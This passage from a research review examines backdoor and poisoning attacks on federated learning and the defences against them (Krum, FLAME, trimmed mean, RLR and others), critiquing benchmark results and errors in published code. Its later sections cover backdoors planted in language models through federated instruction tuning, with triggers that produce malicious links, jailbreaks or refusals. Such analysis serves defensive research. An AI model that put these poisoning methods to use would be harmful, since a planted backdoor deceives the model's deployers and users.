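An optimised pattern still has to be added to the picture. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) returned to semantic triggers, which a person could wear or attach to an object, and called their attack SABLE.

In the first task, eight clients train a model to classify hair as black, blond, brown or grey, using a collection of celebrity photographs called CelebA. Two of the clients are malicious. Each uses an image-editing model to put sunglasses on 300 faces and labels the results "black hair". In the second task, the model recognises German traffic signs. The trigger is a small blue cap above a stop sign, and the attackers label the stop sign as a priority sign. All eight clients take part in every round.

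The malicious clients have both the original and the edited version of each picture they alter. SABLE trains the model to represent the two versions differently while keeping the update small. The comparison attack trains on the same kind of edited pictures, but without separating the two versions or limiting the size of the update. It also doesn't enlarge its updates, so it is closer to ordinary data poisoning than to the model replacement of 2018. The table gives average success rates with ResNet-18 for the faces and VGG-16, another standard image network, for the signs. FilterFL is a filter from 2025.

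| Server's rule | Faces, ordinary poisoning | Faces, SABLE | Signs, ordinary poisoning | Signs, SABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 77.2% | 81.3% | 96.6% | 100.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.0% | 86.5% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 52.1% | 84.5% | 63.4% | 98.4% |
| FLAME | 59.3% | 59.8% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| FilterFL | 62.1% | 87.8% | 89.8% | 90.0% |

SABLE's clearest gain is under Multi-Krum, but main accuracy on the faces was 79.5% there, lower than the 89.9% under ordinary poisoning and the 87.5% when only the six honest clients trained.

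Herath and colleagues conclude that tests with corner patches substantially underestimate the threat from natural triggers. Their experiments can't establish this, because both attacks use the same sunglasses and caps and neither uses a corner patch. The differences in the table therefore come from how the malicious clients train. They also concede that semantic triggers alone do not reliably get past the defences. A direct test would try both the patch and the sunglasses with each training method, on the same data and against the same server.

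Comparisons with other studies are inconclusive. Multi-Krum and FLAME did better against Lian and colleagues' patch trigger, but only 4% of the clients in that study were malicious, compared with a quarter in this one.

Dai and Li give a reason to expect the opposite, at least for durability. A car with racing stripes looks much like any other car, so honest clients' pictures of cars conflict with this backdoor more than with one triggered by an artificial pattern. They inferred this from how the two kinds of trigger responded to one setting of their attack and did not measure the conflict directly. Sunglasses are also common in photographs, so honest clients may have correctly labelled counterexamples, which they would rarely have for a patch.

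The claim about corner patches is therefore plausible but untested. The results do show that FLAME and the trimmed mean can fail against natural triggers when a quarter of the clients are malicious.

### The colour of the trigger

*Color Matters* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026), by the same researchers, varied only the trigger's colour. It used the same hair-colour task, with ten clients, two of them malicious. The malicious clients added black or white masks or sunglasses to faces and tried to make the classifier label black hair as blond or blond hair as black. The table gives average success rates.

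| Trigger and target label | Ordinary poisoning, no defence: black trigger | Ordinary poisoning, no defence: white trigger | SABLE under Multi-Krum: black trigger | SABLE under Multi-Krum: white trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, "blond" | 84.7% | 91.7% | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Mask, "black" | 99.9% | 91.3% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Sunglasses, "blond" | 87.9% | 94.1% | 90.1% | 96.9% |
| Sunglasses, "black" | 96.6% | 93.0% | 97.7% | 94.9% |

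The colour closer to the target hair colour did better in all eight comparisons, by 2.8 to 14.3 percentage points. The largest gap is the least certain, because the black mask's 71.8% has a standard deviation of 35.5 points. The pattern across the eight pairs is more convincing than any single gap, although the pairs share a task and a network.

*Beyond Corner Patches* had described the favourable combination, black sunglasses with "black hair" as the target. White sunglasses would probably have lowered its success rate by only a few points, judging by the last row.

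One possible explanation is that dark pixels near the head already make a clean model slightly more likely to predict "black hair", so the attacker has less to teach it. A natural trigger would then exploit an existing link much as an optimised one does, but without any optimisation. Running an unpoisoned model on faces with the same black and white accessories would test this.

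## Attacks and defences retested under common conditions, 2022 to 2026

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because the experiments used different numbers of attackers, client selection methods and data splits. Several groups have since examined which of these settings are realistic, or have tested many attacks and defences under the same conditions.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) evaluates poisoning attacks as they might occur in production systems. In some of its tests, attackers control 1% of the clients, so if a server picks ten clients per round, about one round in ten includes a malicious client. The paper also tests cross-silo learning, in which organisations such as hospitals each contribute many people's data. Attacks that changed only the training data had a negligible impact there, whether the malicious participants were concentrated in a few organisations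 or spread evenly across all of them. But these tests measure impact by the accuracy of the global model, which a good backdoor barely changes, so they are weak evidence about backdoors.

Retesting backdoor attacks takes a lot of computing, since one test can last hundreds of rounds. FLPoison, a benchmark that Heyi Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, covers both backdoors and general data poisoning but trains its simulated clients one after another. In the same year, Dao and colleagues released BackFed, which includes 14 attacks and 17 defences and trains clients in parallel. BackFed ran a round with 100 CIFAR-10 clients more than seven times as fast as FLPoison.

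### Eleven defences on CIFAR-10

Dao and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 network for 2,000 rounds without attackers, reaching 74% accuracy. The server then applied the defence for 300 rounds, still without attackers, because a defence such as clipping changes the size of later updates. For the next 300 rounds, ten of the 100 clients attacked whenever the server picked them, stamping a trigger on 20 of the 64 images in each batch. The attackers didn't know the defence, and the server had no clean data, so it couldn't use FLTrust.

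The first four columns of figures give the ASR for these repeated attacks, averaged over the last 30 rounds. In the "enlarged" column, all malicious clients instead take part in a single round and enlarge their updates, as in the 2018 model replacement attack. The last column gives main accuracy after training from scratch with the defence and no attack. The paper lists these accuracies under its FEMNIST results, whereas the success rates are for CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages.

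| Defence | Fixed pattern | Edge case | A3FL | IBA | Enlarged, one round | Main accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 58.2 | 46.6 | 96.9 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 74.8 |
| Median | 59.5 | 50.7 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 49.8 | 54.1 |
| RFA | 81.0 | 54.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 23.3 | 68.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 57.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 70.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 100.0 | 75.8 | 68.2 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 14.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 10.2 |
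| RLR | 11.3 | 2.8 | 64.5 | 60.8 | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 73.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2 | 35.4 | 60.5 | 100.0 | – | 72.5 |
| FLAME | 84.2 | 58.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 | – | 72.6 |
| DeepSight | 68.2 | 49.7 | 96.9 | 100.0 | – | 73.7 |
| FLDetector | 51.9 | 41.9 | 93.5 | 100.0 | – | 74.1 |

Only Krum, Multi-Krum and RLR did much against the fixed pattern. With six of the other defences, the ASR was higher than with none.

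The server's learning rate may account for part of that increase. Dao and colleagues set this rate to 0.1 for the defences that use one, although they recommend 0.4 to 0.6. If FedAvg and norm clipping moved the model by only a tenth of the average update, while the trimmed mean, RFA and FoolsGold applied their results in full, the backdoor would grow and fade faster under those three rules. The lifespans on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. After the attack, the fixed-pattern backdoor lasted 263 rounds under FedAvg and 127 under clipping, but only 20 under the trimmed mean, 30 under FoolsGold and 70 under RFA. The learning rate can't explain everything, because on FEMNIST the higher success rates recur without the shorter lifespans. Still, the gap between 58.2% and 82.6% is poor evidence that trimming helps an attacker.

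### Why Krum and the trimmed mean trade places

The trimmed mean failed against the repeated fixed-pattern attack and stopped the enlarged one, while Krum did the reverse.

The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each weight. A client that trains on a mixture of stamped and ordinary images returns values that, for most weights, fall within the range of the honest clients' values, so trimming seldom removes them. If the client enlarges its update, its values become the extremes for almost every weight, and trimming removes nearly all of them.

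Krum compares whole updates, so an ordinary poisoned update can lie farther from the others than honest updates do, even if none of its individual values is extreme. When it does, and an average round has about one attacker, Krum usually selects an honest client's update.

Dao and colleagues say Krum fails against enlarged updates because these are far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum treats them as the consensus. This explanation is incomplete. With ten updates and three expected attackers, Krum sums each update's squared distances to its five nearest neighbours and selects the update with the lowest sum. If two updates were enlarged, each one's sum would include four distant honest updates, so Krum would select neither. If six were enlarged, each could have the other five as its nearest neighbours, but then the trimmed mean would fail too, because it can't drop six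 of ten values from one end.

Both results could occur together if Krum were set to expect more attackers than its guarantee allows. If it expected five among ten, it would compare each update with only its three nearest neighbours, and could then select one of four nearly identical enlarged updates. A trimmed mean that drops four values at each end would still remove them. Krum also failed on only one of the two data sets. On EMNIST, it held the same attack to 0.6%.

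### Filters that remove the wrong clients

Multi-Krum's results depend on information that no real server has. In each round, Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates, and it removed that many. Its precision (the share of removed updates that were malicious) therefore equals its recall (the share of malicious updates that it removed). Both were 83% for the fixed pattern. Its false-alarm rate was 0% only because it removes nothing when it is given a count of zero malicious updates.

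The paper also overstates what Multi-Krum achieved. Its text puts the fixed-pattern, split-trigger and edge-case attacks all below 20%, but its table gives 35.4% for edge cases, not far below the 46.6% without a defence. The paper calls Multi-Krum the best detector, and its precision was the highest on CIFAR-10. But on FEMNIST, where the server picked 30 clients per round, Multi-Krum found only 26% of the malicious updates in the fixed-pattern attack and 2% in the edge-case attack, while DeepSight found 94% and 57%.

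On CIFAR-10, FLAME was less precise at filtering out malicious updates than random removal would be. In rounds with at least one attacker, about 15% of the updates are malicious on average, so removing updates at random would give a precision of about 15%. FLAME's precision was 4.1% for the fixed pattern. It mostly removed honest clients, presumably because their data varied, and the poisoned updates then counted for more in the average. In the paper's FEMNIST results, FLAME rejected 39% of the clients even in rounds without attackers.

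Lian and colleagues got much better results from FLAME, which held the attack success rate to at most 27.7% for a patch trigger on CIFAR-10. Only 4% of their clients were malicious, compared with 10% in BackFed. The two versions of FLAME may also differ, because the original paper is ambiguous about what the filter compares. Dao and colleagues warn that FLAME's clustering is sensitive to its settings and that their own code may contain errors.

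On CIFAR-10, FLDetector had exactly 40% precision and 20% recall against each of the five attacks. These figures are consistent with it excluding the same five clients, two of them malicious, each time. Dao and colleagues conclude that FLDetector harms the global model by removing too many honest clients, but the model trained with it had the highest main-task accuracy in the table.

### Triggers that work before the attack

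IBA, which generates faint noise for each image, reached a 100% success rate under ten of the eleven defences. Multi-Krum removed 82% of the malicious updates in that test but did not lower the success rate.

A likely reason, which Dao and colleagues found, is that an optimised trigger is already an adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, such triggers had an ASR as high as 60% before any poisoning, and poisoning only raised it to 100%. IBA's 60.8% ASR under RLR might therefore mean that RLR removed nearly everything the poisoning had added, although the ASR under RLR had reached 100% at some point during the test.

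Multi-Krum's precision and recall stayed above 80% for optimised triggers, though the paper's summary wrongly describes both as near-random under every filter. BackdoorIndicator, a 2024 filter that gives the global model an extra task and checks how the returned models perform on it, held A3FL to 17.2%. However, in the FEMNIST results it flagged 99% of honest clients in rounds without attackers, and main accuracy was only 61.3%.

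Optimised triggers have practical drawbacks for the attacker too. IBA's malicious clients keep training their noise generator until it succeeds often enough on the local model, so they could miss a server's deadline. Attackers using A3FL or IBA also have to share the current trigger with each other. In the conference abstract, Dao and colleagues conclude that most of the attacks need so much training time that server deadlines could stop them.

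### The cost in main accuracy

RLR is the only defence in the table that noticeably weakened IBA, but a model trained with it from the start classified only 27.9% of ordinary images correctly. Ozdayi and colleagues had measured an accuracy loss of half a percentage point, but they used Fashion-MNIST divided evenly among clients. When clients' data differ, honest clients disagree about which way to change many weights, and RLR reverses the change to each of those weights.

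RLR was also unstable. In all five repeated attacks on CIFAR-10, the ASR reached 100% in at least one round, though its average over the last 30 rounds was as low as 2.8% in the edge-case test. That backdoor still had a lifespan of 133 rounds in the paper's results, so its success rate must have risen again after the attack.

Main accuracy was only 10.2% with FoolsGold and 54.1% with the median. Krum lowered it by 6.6 percentage points. Norm clipping and the four filters in the table each lowered it by less than 2.5 points, because they leave most of the updates they pass on to the average unchanged.

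The accuracy figures come from models trained from scratch, but the attacks started from a model already trained for 2,000 rounds under FedAvg. A defence can therefore look usable in the attack tests even if no operator could have trained the model with it.

### Split triggers, rare inputs and lasting backdoors

With random selection, the split-trigger attack DBA had an ASR of 37.8% on CIFAR-10 under FedAvg, compared with 58.2% for the fixed pattern with the same number of pixels. On FEMNIST the rates were 0.2% and 65.2%. Dao and colleagues attribute DBA's weakness to the model learning different pieces of the trigger in different rounds under random selection. In the original tests, the server picked all attackers together, so the model learned all the pieces at once. In a later retest, Lian and colleagues found smaller differences when both kinds of attack had suitable training settings.

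Dao and colleagues describe edge-case backdoors as generally longer-lasting than fixed patterns. On FEMNIST under FedAvg, the edge-case backdoor lasted 198 rounds and the fixed pattern lasted 48. On CIFAR-10, the edge-case backdoor had a lifespan of 0 and the fixed pattern 263. But lifespan counts only rounds with an ASR above 50%, and the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10 never rose above 50.5%. A backdoor that stayed at 45% for 300 rounds would also have a lifespan of 0, so a low lifespan can mean that a backdoor was weak rather than short-lived.

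Neurotoxin and Chameleon, the two attacks designed to last, were originally tested with all malicious clients holding the same data, a condition that earlier papers seldom discussed. When Dao and colleagues gave each malicious client its own data, both attacks became less effective. In Neurotoxin, each attacker uses its own data to find weights that honest training rarely changes, so attackers with different data choose different weights. Together they alter more of the model, including weights that honest clients do change, so honest training erases the backdoor sooner.

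An attacker who runs all the malicious clients could copy one data set to each of them, so the original assumption is plausible. It fits fake clients better than hijacked phones, which already contain their owners' data.

Model replacement remained effective on text when the server used plain averaging. On next-word prediction with Reddit posts and sentiment analysis of tweets, the attack success rate stayed above 95% during 200 rounds of attack and for 200 rounds afterwards. But the attackers controlled 10% of the clients, which meant more than 8,000 users in the Reddit task, and poisoned all their training examples.

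### Errors in code and measurement

Dao and colleagues also reviewed the published code of several attacks and found bugs that "artificially inflate" the reported results.

The most common error, made in most of the attacks, was to add the trigger after the image had been rescaled. A trigger belongs in the original image, because that is what an attacker can edit. Programs usually rescale an image before it reaches the network, for example by subtracting 0.5 from each pixel's brightness and dividing the result by 0.25, so that black (0) becomes −2 and white (1) becomes 2. On that scale, a corner pixel set to 1 is light grey, not white, and one set to 3 has an original brightness of 1.25, which no image can have.

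Dao and colleagues list a related error in A3FL, whose code allows triggered inputs to range from −2 to 2. They say inputs must lie between 0 and 1, and report that the attack became much weaker after they corrected the range. Whether the original range was a mistake depends on how the code rescales its images. They are right if the images are unscaled. With the rescaling in the example, however, −2 to 2 is exactly the range from black to white, and a limit of 0 to 1 would restrict the trigger to the lighter greys.

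The code for 3DFed, a 2023 attack designed to avoid detection, miscalculates the distances that DeepSight uses to group clients. This makes DeepSight worse at finding malicious updates, so 3DFed's reported success against it came partly from this bug. Neurotoxin's code trains and tests the backdoor on the same data, so a network could score well by memorising examples without learning a general rule.

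Measurement errors are easier to avoid. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) excludes images of the target class from the attack success rate (ASR). *Federated Art Chase* (2026) does the same and also measures how often the model gives the target label without an attack. That rate is usually close to zero for a fixed trigger pattern, so it matters mainly for optimised triggers. In the *Federated Art Chase* test with "donut" as the target label, the ASR was 0.73% when 2.0% of all training images carried the trigger and 21.87% when 6.8% did.

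### Retests on network traffic

BackFed reports no margins of error, although results can depend heavily on the random seed. *PVBRF-ID* (2026) tests defences for a classifier that detects attacks on computer networks. The backdoor makes the classifier label attack traffic as normal. In ten runs with different seeds, Multi-Krum stopped the backdoor almost completely in some and failed completely in the others, so a single run could have made it look either effective or useless. (The paper describes an even split, but its mean backdoor success rate of 40.1% and its margin of error fit four failures and six successes.)

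The trimmed mean held the same backdoor to an ASR of 5.4%, compared with 100% under FedAvg. In BackFed, the fixed pattern reached 82.6% against the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, so the defence's success in one field does little to predict its success in another. Norm clipping was more consistent. In the network tests, clipping alone had no effect when attackers sent updates of ordinary size, but it reduced the ASR to 4.8% when they tripled their updates. BackFed's results for ordinary and enlarged updates were similar to those in the network tests.

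*When Does Trust Help?* (2026) retests FLTrust on another network traffic dataset. FLTrust raised accuracy from 73.9% to 91.1% but lowered the attack success rate (ASR) only from 95.0% to 93.0%. Cao and colleagues had reported an ASR of 2% on CIFAR-10, where the attackers multiplied their updates by 100. FLTrust's rescaling greatly weakens enlarged updates but has little effect on poisoned updates of normal size and direction.

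### When a defence must succeed

Several of these retests show the same division: a defence stops enlarged updates and lets ordinary ones through. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, build a theory on it. They describe an attack by its deviation, the expected distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one:

$$\delta = \left\| \mathbb{E}\big[\bar\Delta_{\text{honest}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\bar\Delta_{\text{malicious}}\big] \right\| .$$

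Filters and robust aggregation, called the anvil, work best when $\delta$ is large, because most clients are honest and a distant update stands out. But these defences have to accept small deviations, or the model couldn't learn from its clients.

One defence repairs the global model after aggregation. The server trains the model further on a small set of clean examples, which brings it closer to a model that was never exposed to the backdoor. This removes a weak backdoor quickly, but removing a strong one takes so much retraining that the model loses what it learned from the clients.

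Suppose the anvil defence stops every attack with a deviation above $\delta_1$, and the hammer defence removes every backdoor with a deviation below $\delta_2$. If $\delta_1$ is 5 and $\delta_2$ is 3, an attack with a deviation of 4 may survive both. If better retraining raises $\delta_2$ to 6, the two ranges overlap and no attack survives. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences has $\delta_2 \ge \delta_1$. They also conclude that two defences of the same kind, such as a filter combined with clipping, always leave a gap in coverage.

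The argument is informal, and it describes an update only by its distance from the honest average. Two updates at the same distance can point in different directions, and one may survive retraining better than the other. One of the paper's own results also fits the theory badly. Two attackers with very large updates defeated the median of means, which averages clients' updates in random groups and takes the median of the group averages. According to the theory, this kind of defence should stop an attack whenever the deviation is large enough.

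### Filters combined with retraining

Fenaux and colleagues tested their theory with 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious. The attacker knows the defence and its settings, and learns every honest update in a round before sending its own. A real attacker is unlikely to know this much, but a defence that withstands this attacker should also withstand weaker ones.

The assumptions about the server are also generous. It holds 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set, slightly fewer than the average client has. Dao and colleagues had ruled out giving the server clean data because this would conflict with the privacy that federated learning promises. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the data could come from a trusted client, a public source or volunteers.

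For the retraining, they adapted super-fine-tuning, a method for ordinary networks that varies the learning rate on a fixed schedule. Its high initial rate often destroyed federated models, so they limited the size of each step. The table gives the fewest attackers that broke each defence on CIFAR-10, first alone and then with retraining. The last two columns refer to the version with retraining and presumably give the results for eight attackers where no number succeeded. Multi-Metrics is a 2023 filter that combines three distance measures.

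| Defence | Alone | With retraining | ASR | Main accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

Retraining alone failed against a single attacker, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 87.5%. Combining it with a filter clearly lowered the ASR, including on non-IID data, where the three best combinations kept it between 12.6% and 37.9%. Against older attacks whose designers didn't know about the defence, the ASR was at most 4.0%, except for model replacement under Krum with retraining, which reached 21.7%.

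Fenaux and colleagues call the three best combinations "undefeated", but they count a defence as broken only when the ASR reaches 50%. An attacker who succeeds with 37.9% of triggered images can try again with another image. The combinations also reduce accuracy by more than the paper's phrase "minimal degradation" suggests. Without a defence, the model with eight attackers had a main accuracy of 84.6%, which is 5 to 10 percentage points higher than with the three combinations.

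The evidence that existing defences fail is also narrower than the introduction implies. Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks on 13 defences but ran only seven of the attacks, assuming the rest would work equally well.

The attacks used against each combination of filter and retraining were designed for the filter alone. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on a filter is also the best attack on that filter with retraining, because in both cases the attacker wants the largest deviation that the filter will accept. This follows only if the attack's success depends solely on the size of the deviation. An attacker who also took the retraining into account might do better.

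None of the older attacks in these tests optimised its trigger. Dao and colleagues found that optimised triggers could succeed up to 60% of the time on a model that no attacker had influenced, which is the best retraining can restore. By the 50% standard, these triggers could therefore succeed even if retraining removed all of the attacker's influence.

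## Why newer attacks are still measured against the classic defences

Attack papers from 2026 still report tests against Krum (2017) and FLAME (2021), although both often failed in the retests. Herath and colleagues write that FLAME, FLTrust and related methods have become "standard baselines". They worked on classification, using sunglasses and blue caps as triggers, but other researchers run the same defences on models that aren't classifiers.

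In self-supervised learning, clients train an encoder on pictures without labels. The encoder is a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers called its representation, and somebody else later trains a small classifier on these representations. Three papers from one research group present attacks on this kind of training. *IPBA* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) hides the trigger in faint changes to the whole picture. *HPE* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a trigger of fixed size and is designed to make the backdoor last. *ADCA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the trigger among several clients.

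In instruction tuning, clients train a language model on questions and answers. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) and *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) study poisoned examples that honest clients collect by accident. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies malicious clients. The table lists only the classic defences in each paper's comparison.

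| Paper | Trigger leads to | Success means | Classic defences | ASR under them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herath and colleagues | A class label | The model gives that label | Trimmed mean, Multi-Krum, FLAME | 60–99% |
| IPBA | The representation of a target class | A later classifier gives the target label | Krum, trimmed mean, FoolsGold, FLAME | 90–98% |
| HPE | The same | The same | Krum, FLTrust, FoolsGold, FLAME | 92–98% |
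| ADCA | The same | The same | FLAME, FLTrust | 88–93% |
| Zhao, Hu and Liu | A chosen answer | The model gives that answer | Krum | Near 0% if under half of clients hold poisoned data, high above half |
| ProtegoFed | A fixed sentence | Exact match | Krum, median, trimmed mean | Over 90% in 37 of 48 tests |
| FedGraph | A label or a kind of answer | Depends on the goal | FLAME | 2–93% |

Five of the seven comparisons include Krum or Multi-Krum, and five include FLAME. None of the seven includes norm clipping, RLR, DeepSight or FLDetector. The omission of RLR matters because it was the only classic defence that noticeably weakened IBA in Dao and colleagues' benchmark.

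### What makes an old defence easy to reuse

Herath and colleagues say one reason for the choice is that these methods have guarantees when the number of malicious clients is bounded. But the guarantees for Krum and the trimmed mean concern convergence on the ordinary task, so they can't explain the use of these rules to test a backdoor. Four practical advantages explain it better.

When an attack aims to give every triggered input the same label, a program can count its successes, and nobody has to judge whether an answer was harmful. Adding another defence to the comparison then takes one more training run, and the result is a single success rate.

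Most of the classic defences also treat an update as a plain list of numbers, so the same code can run on updates from an image classifier or a language model.

The assumptions behind the classic defences are also public, so a reader can tell in advance whether a test satisfies them. Public code is less useful than it could be, because two implementations of FLAME may behave differently.

The last advantage is that readers can compare results across papers. If everyone tests against FLAME, a reader can in principle rank attacks that no one has tested together. This works only when the other experimental conditions match, and they did not in the papers that Lian and colleagues audited.

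### Backdoors in an encoder

An encoder learns from pairs of pictures. The client crops and recolours one photograph in two different ways, and training brings the two representations together while pushing those of other photographs away. Since there are no labels, an attacker can't relabel a patched car as a bird. Instead, the malicious client trains the encoder to represent patched pictures like ordinary pictures of the target class:

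$$\max_\theta \; \sum_{x} s\big(E_\theta(\varphi(x)),\; E_\theta(x_t)\big).$$

Here $E_\theta$ is the encoder, $\varphi$ adds the trigger, $x_t$ is a picture from the target class, and $s$ is cosine similarity. The encoder gives a car with the trigger patch nearly the same representation as a bird. If a company later trains a classifier on this encoder, the classifier labels the patched car "bird", even though the company's own training photographs are clean and correctly labelled.

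The success rate is still a percentage of triggered pictures, but it now depends on a second model that the attacker doesn't control. This isn't a problem when the later task includes the target class, as when an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 is used to classify STL-10, a set of photographs with almost the same classes. But the group also tests its attacks on traffic signs, which CIFAR-10 doesn't contain. *HPE* assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the later task, but either the attacker had pictures of the target sign or the experimenters chose the target after seeing which label the triggered pictures received. In the second case, a high rate would show that these pictures all receive the same label, but not that the attacker can choose that label.

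*IPBA* reports the trigger's success rate on a clean encoder, a control that many attack papers lack. The rate was 10.7% after training on CIFAR-10 and 12.8% on STL-10. With ten classes, pictures that already belong to the target class would account for about 10 points of each rate, so poisoning produced most of the 96.1% and 99.9% success that IPBA reached without a defence.

Some of the corresponding figures in *HPE* look wrong, possibly because of a copying error. For encoders trained on ImageNet-100, *HPE* gives clean rates of 11.72% and 5.28% under two data splits, exactly the figures that *IPBA* gives for Tiny-ImageNet. The later task in *HPE* appears to have 100 classes, so a clean model's rate should be nearer 1%.

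Old defences transfer to encoders more easily than old attacks do. When Wang and colleagues used the faint noise of IBA as a trigger in self-supervised training, it succeeded only 9% to 35% of the time. They attribute the low success rate to the random recolouring that clients apply during training. An encoder learns to represent a photograph the same way whether or not its colours have shifted, so it also tends to ignore a trigger that resembles a colour shift.

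The classic defences did very little against the new attacks. On CIFAR-10, Krum lowered the success rate of IPBA, IBA's successor in this setting, from 96.1% to 95.7%. One of the five clients was an attacker, and five is the smallest number of clients for which Krum's guarantee holds against one attacker. On STL-10, the classifier's accuracy under IPBA fell from 87.2% without a defence to between 75.2% and 81.4% with one, a larger loss than the IPBA paper's description of accuracy as "relatively stable" suggests.

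EmInspector (2024), a defence designed for this setting, compares the representations that the clients' encoders produce. It reduced ADCA's success rate to between 45% and 51%, while FLAME and FLTrust left it at 88% or more. But EmInspector left the success rates of IPBA and HPE above 92%. The three papers share authors and much of their method, so they do not independently confirm that the classic defences fail on encoders.

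*ADCA* also overstates its lead over DBA, the older split-trigger attack. It reports a gap of 40.2 percentage points, but this compares its own 96.6% on STL-10 with DBA's 56.3% on traffic signs. DBA reached 63.8% on STL-10, so the gap there is 32.8 points. The older attacks may not have suited self-supervised training in the first place.

### Honest clients with poisoned data

In the two studies of poisoned instruction data, the attacker never joins the training but publishes questions and answers that honest clients later collect. The trigger can be an ordinary word such as "Firstly" or a meaningless string such as "cf". In *ProtegoFed*, the target answer is a fixed sentence that invites the user to click a malicious link. A clean model would hardly ever produce that sentence, so successful attacks are as easy to count as they are for a classifier.

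Averaging offers less protection here than it does against a single malicious client. Let $\rho$ be the share of clients with poisoned data, all with equal weight. The average update is

$$\bar\Delta = \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}} + \rho\,\big(\bar\Delta_{\text{poisoned}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}}\big).$$

If one client in ten has poisoned data, a tenth of the difference between the two groups remains in the average. If all ten have it, the whole difference remains, so nobody needs to enlarge an update, and no update is an outlier.

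Zhao, Hu and Liu tested this with ten clients and two language models of about seven billion weights. They poisoned a tenth of each affected client's examples. Without a defence, the backdoor's success rate was above 60% with four affected clients but below 1% with one, which left a defence almost nothing to remove. Krum and FreqFed, a newer filter that compares the frequency components of updates, kept the rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients were affected. Both failed when more than half were affected. Krum's guarantee covers at most three affected clients out of ten, but it also worked with four.

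The paper's experiments support the claim that Krum and FreqFed fail once most clients are affected, as the assumptions behind both defences would lead one to expect. This is narrower than the claim in the abstract that existing defences are "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat.

*ProtegoFed* tested the extreme case in which all 25 clients have the same share of poisoned examples, 10%. Krum therefore always selects a poisoned update, and the median and the trimmed mean have no clean majority. Across four data sets and four kinds of trigger, the attack success rate stayed above 90% in 37 of the 48 tests of these three rules.

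The exceptions are harder to explain. When the trigger was a biblical writing style, the success rate on one data set fell from 99.3% to 18.9% under Krum, 9.1% under the median and 8.3% under the trimmed mean. With the same trigger on another data set, the median reduced the rate to 22.1%, but Krum and the trimmed mean left it above 99%. None of these rules has an obvious way to remove a backdoor that all clients share. Repeated runs would show whether the drops are real.

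The defence in *ProtegoFed* inspects the training examples instead of the updates. Before training, each client groups its examples by the gradients they produce and sends the server the centre of its largest group. The server combines these centres into a common reference for clean data, and each client keeps only the examples that fall into the same group as the reference. This removed 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 16 tests. The defence relies on clients that want to clean their data, so it cannot replace Krum or FLAME when a client is malicious.

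### Success without the trigger

Counting how often a model outputs a fixed sentence is easy. In *FedGraph*, some malicious clients had broader goals, such as making the model comply with harmful requests (a jailbreak), give negative answers or refuse to answer. Chen and colleagues measured how often each model behaved in these ways with and without the trigger. The table shows their results for a LLaMA model and a simple word trigger, with the rate without the trigger first.

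| Attacker's goal | FedAvg | FLAME | FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 44% / 48% | 39% / 43% | 1% / 1% |
| Negative answers | 0% / 71% | 5% / 77% | 0% / 0% |
| Refusal | 0% / 50% | 0% / 49% | 0% / 0% |
| Wrong sentiment label | 51% / 73% | 43% / 79% | 34% / 46% |

Under FedAvg, the jailbreak rate was only 4 percentage points higher with the trigger than without it. The malicious clients had made the model less safe in general. The rate with the trigger would look like a moderately successful backdoor if the paper reported it alone. FedGraph, the new defence, reduced both rates to 1%, which suggests that the malicious updates had caused the jailbreaks.

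The last row shows the opposite error. The abstract reports that FedGraph "consistently reduces attack success rates to below 10%", but here the rate is 46%. Much of that 46% is not due to the backdoor, because the model gives the attacker's label 34% of the time even without the trigger. With only two possible labels, even a harmless model will often give the attacker's label. The difference between the two rates is a better measure of the trigger's effect, and FedGraph lowered it from 22 percentage points to 12.

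FLAME hardly changed the results for LLaMA, even though at most four of the ten clients were malicious, leaving the honest majority it requires. Chen and colleagues attribute this to malicious clients sending similar updates because they share a goal, while honest clients' updates are scattered because their data differ. If four malicious updates lie close together, the majority cluster that FLAME identifies may consist of those four and two honest neighbours.

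FedGraph treats too much agreement between clients as a sign of an attack. It links clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and looks for unusual positions in the resulting network. Fung and colleagues built FoolsGold on the same idea in 2018, but the main comparison in *FedGraph* omits it, although it includes FLAME and FreqFed. FoolsGold would be the most informative classic baseline because it would show how much the network analysis adds to the older idea.

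### Which defences carry over

Krum, the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, norm clipping and FLAME run unchanged on an encoder or a language model, and RLR and FLDetector should too. But they may not measure anything useful on these models.

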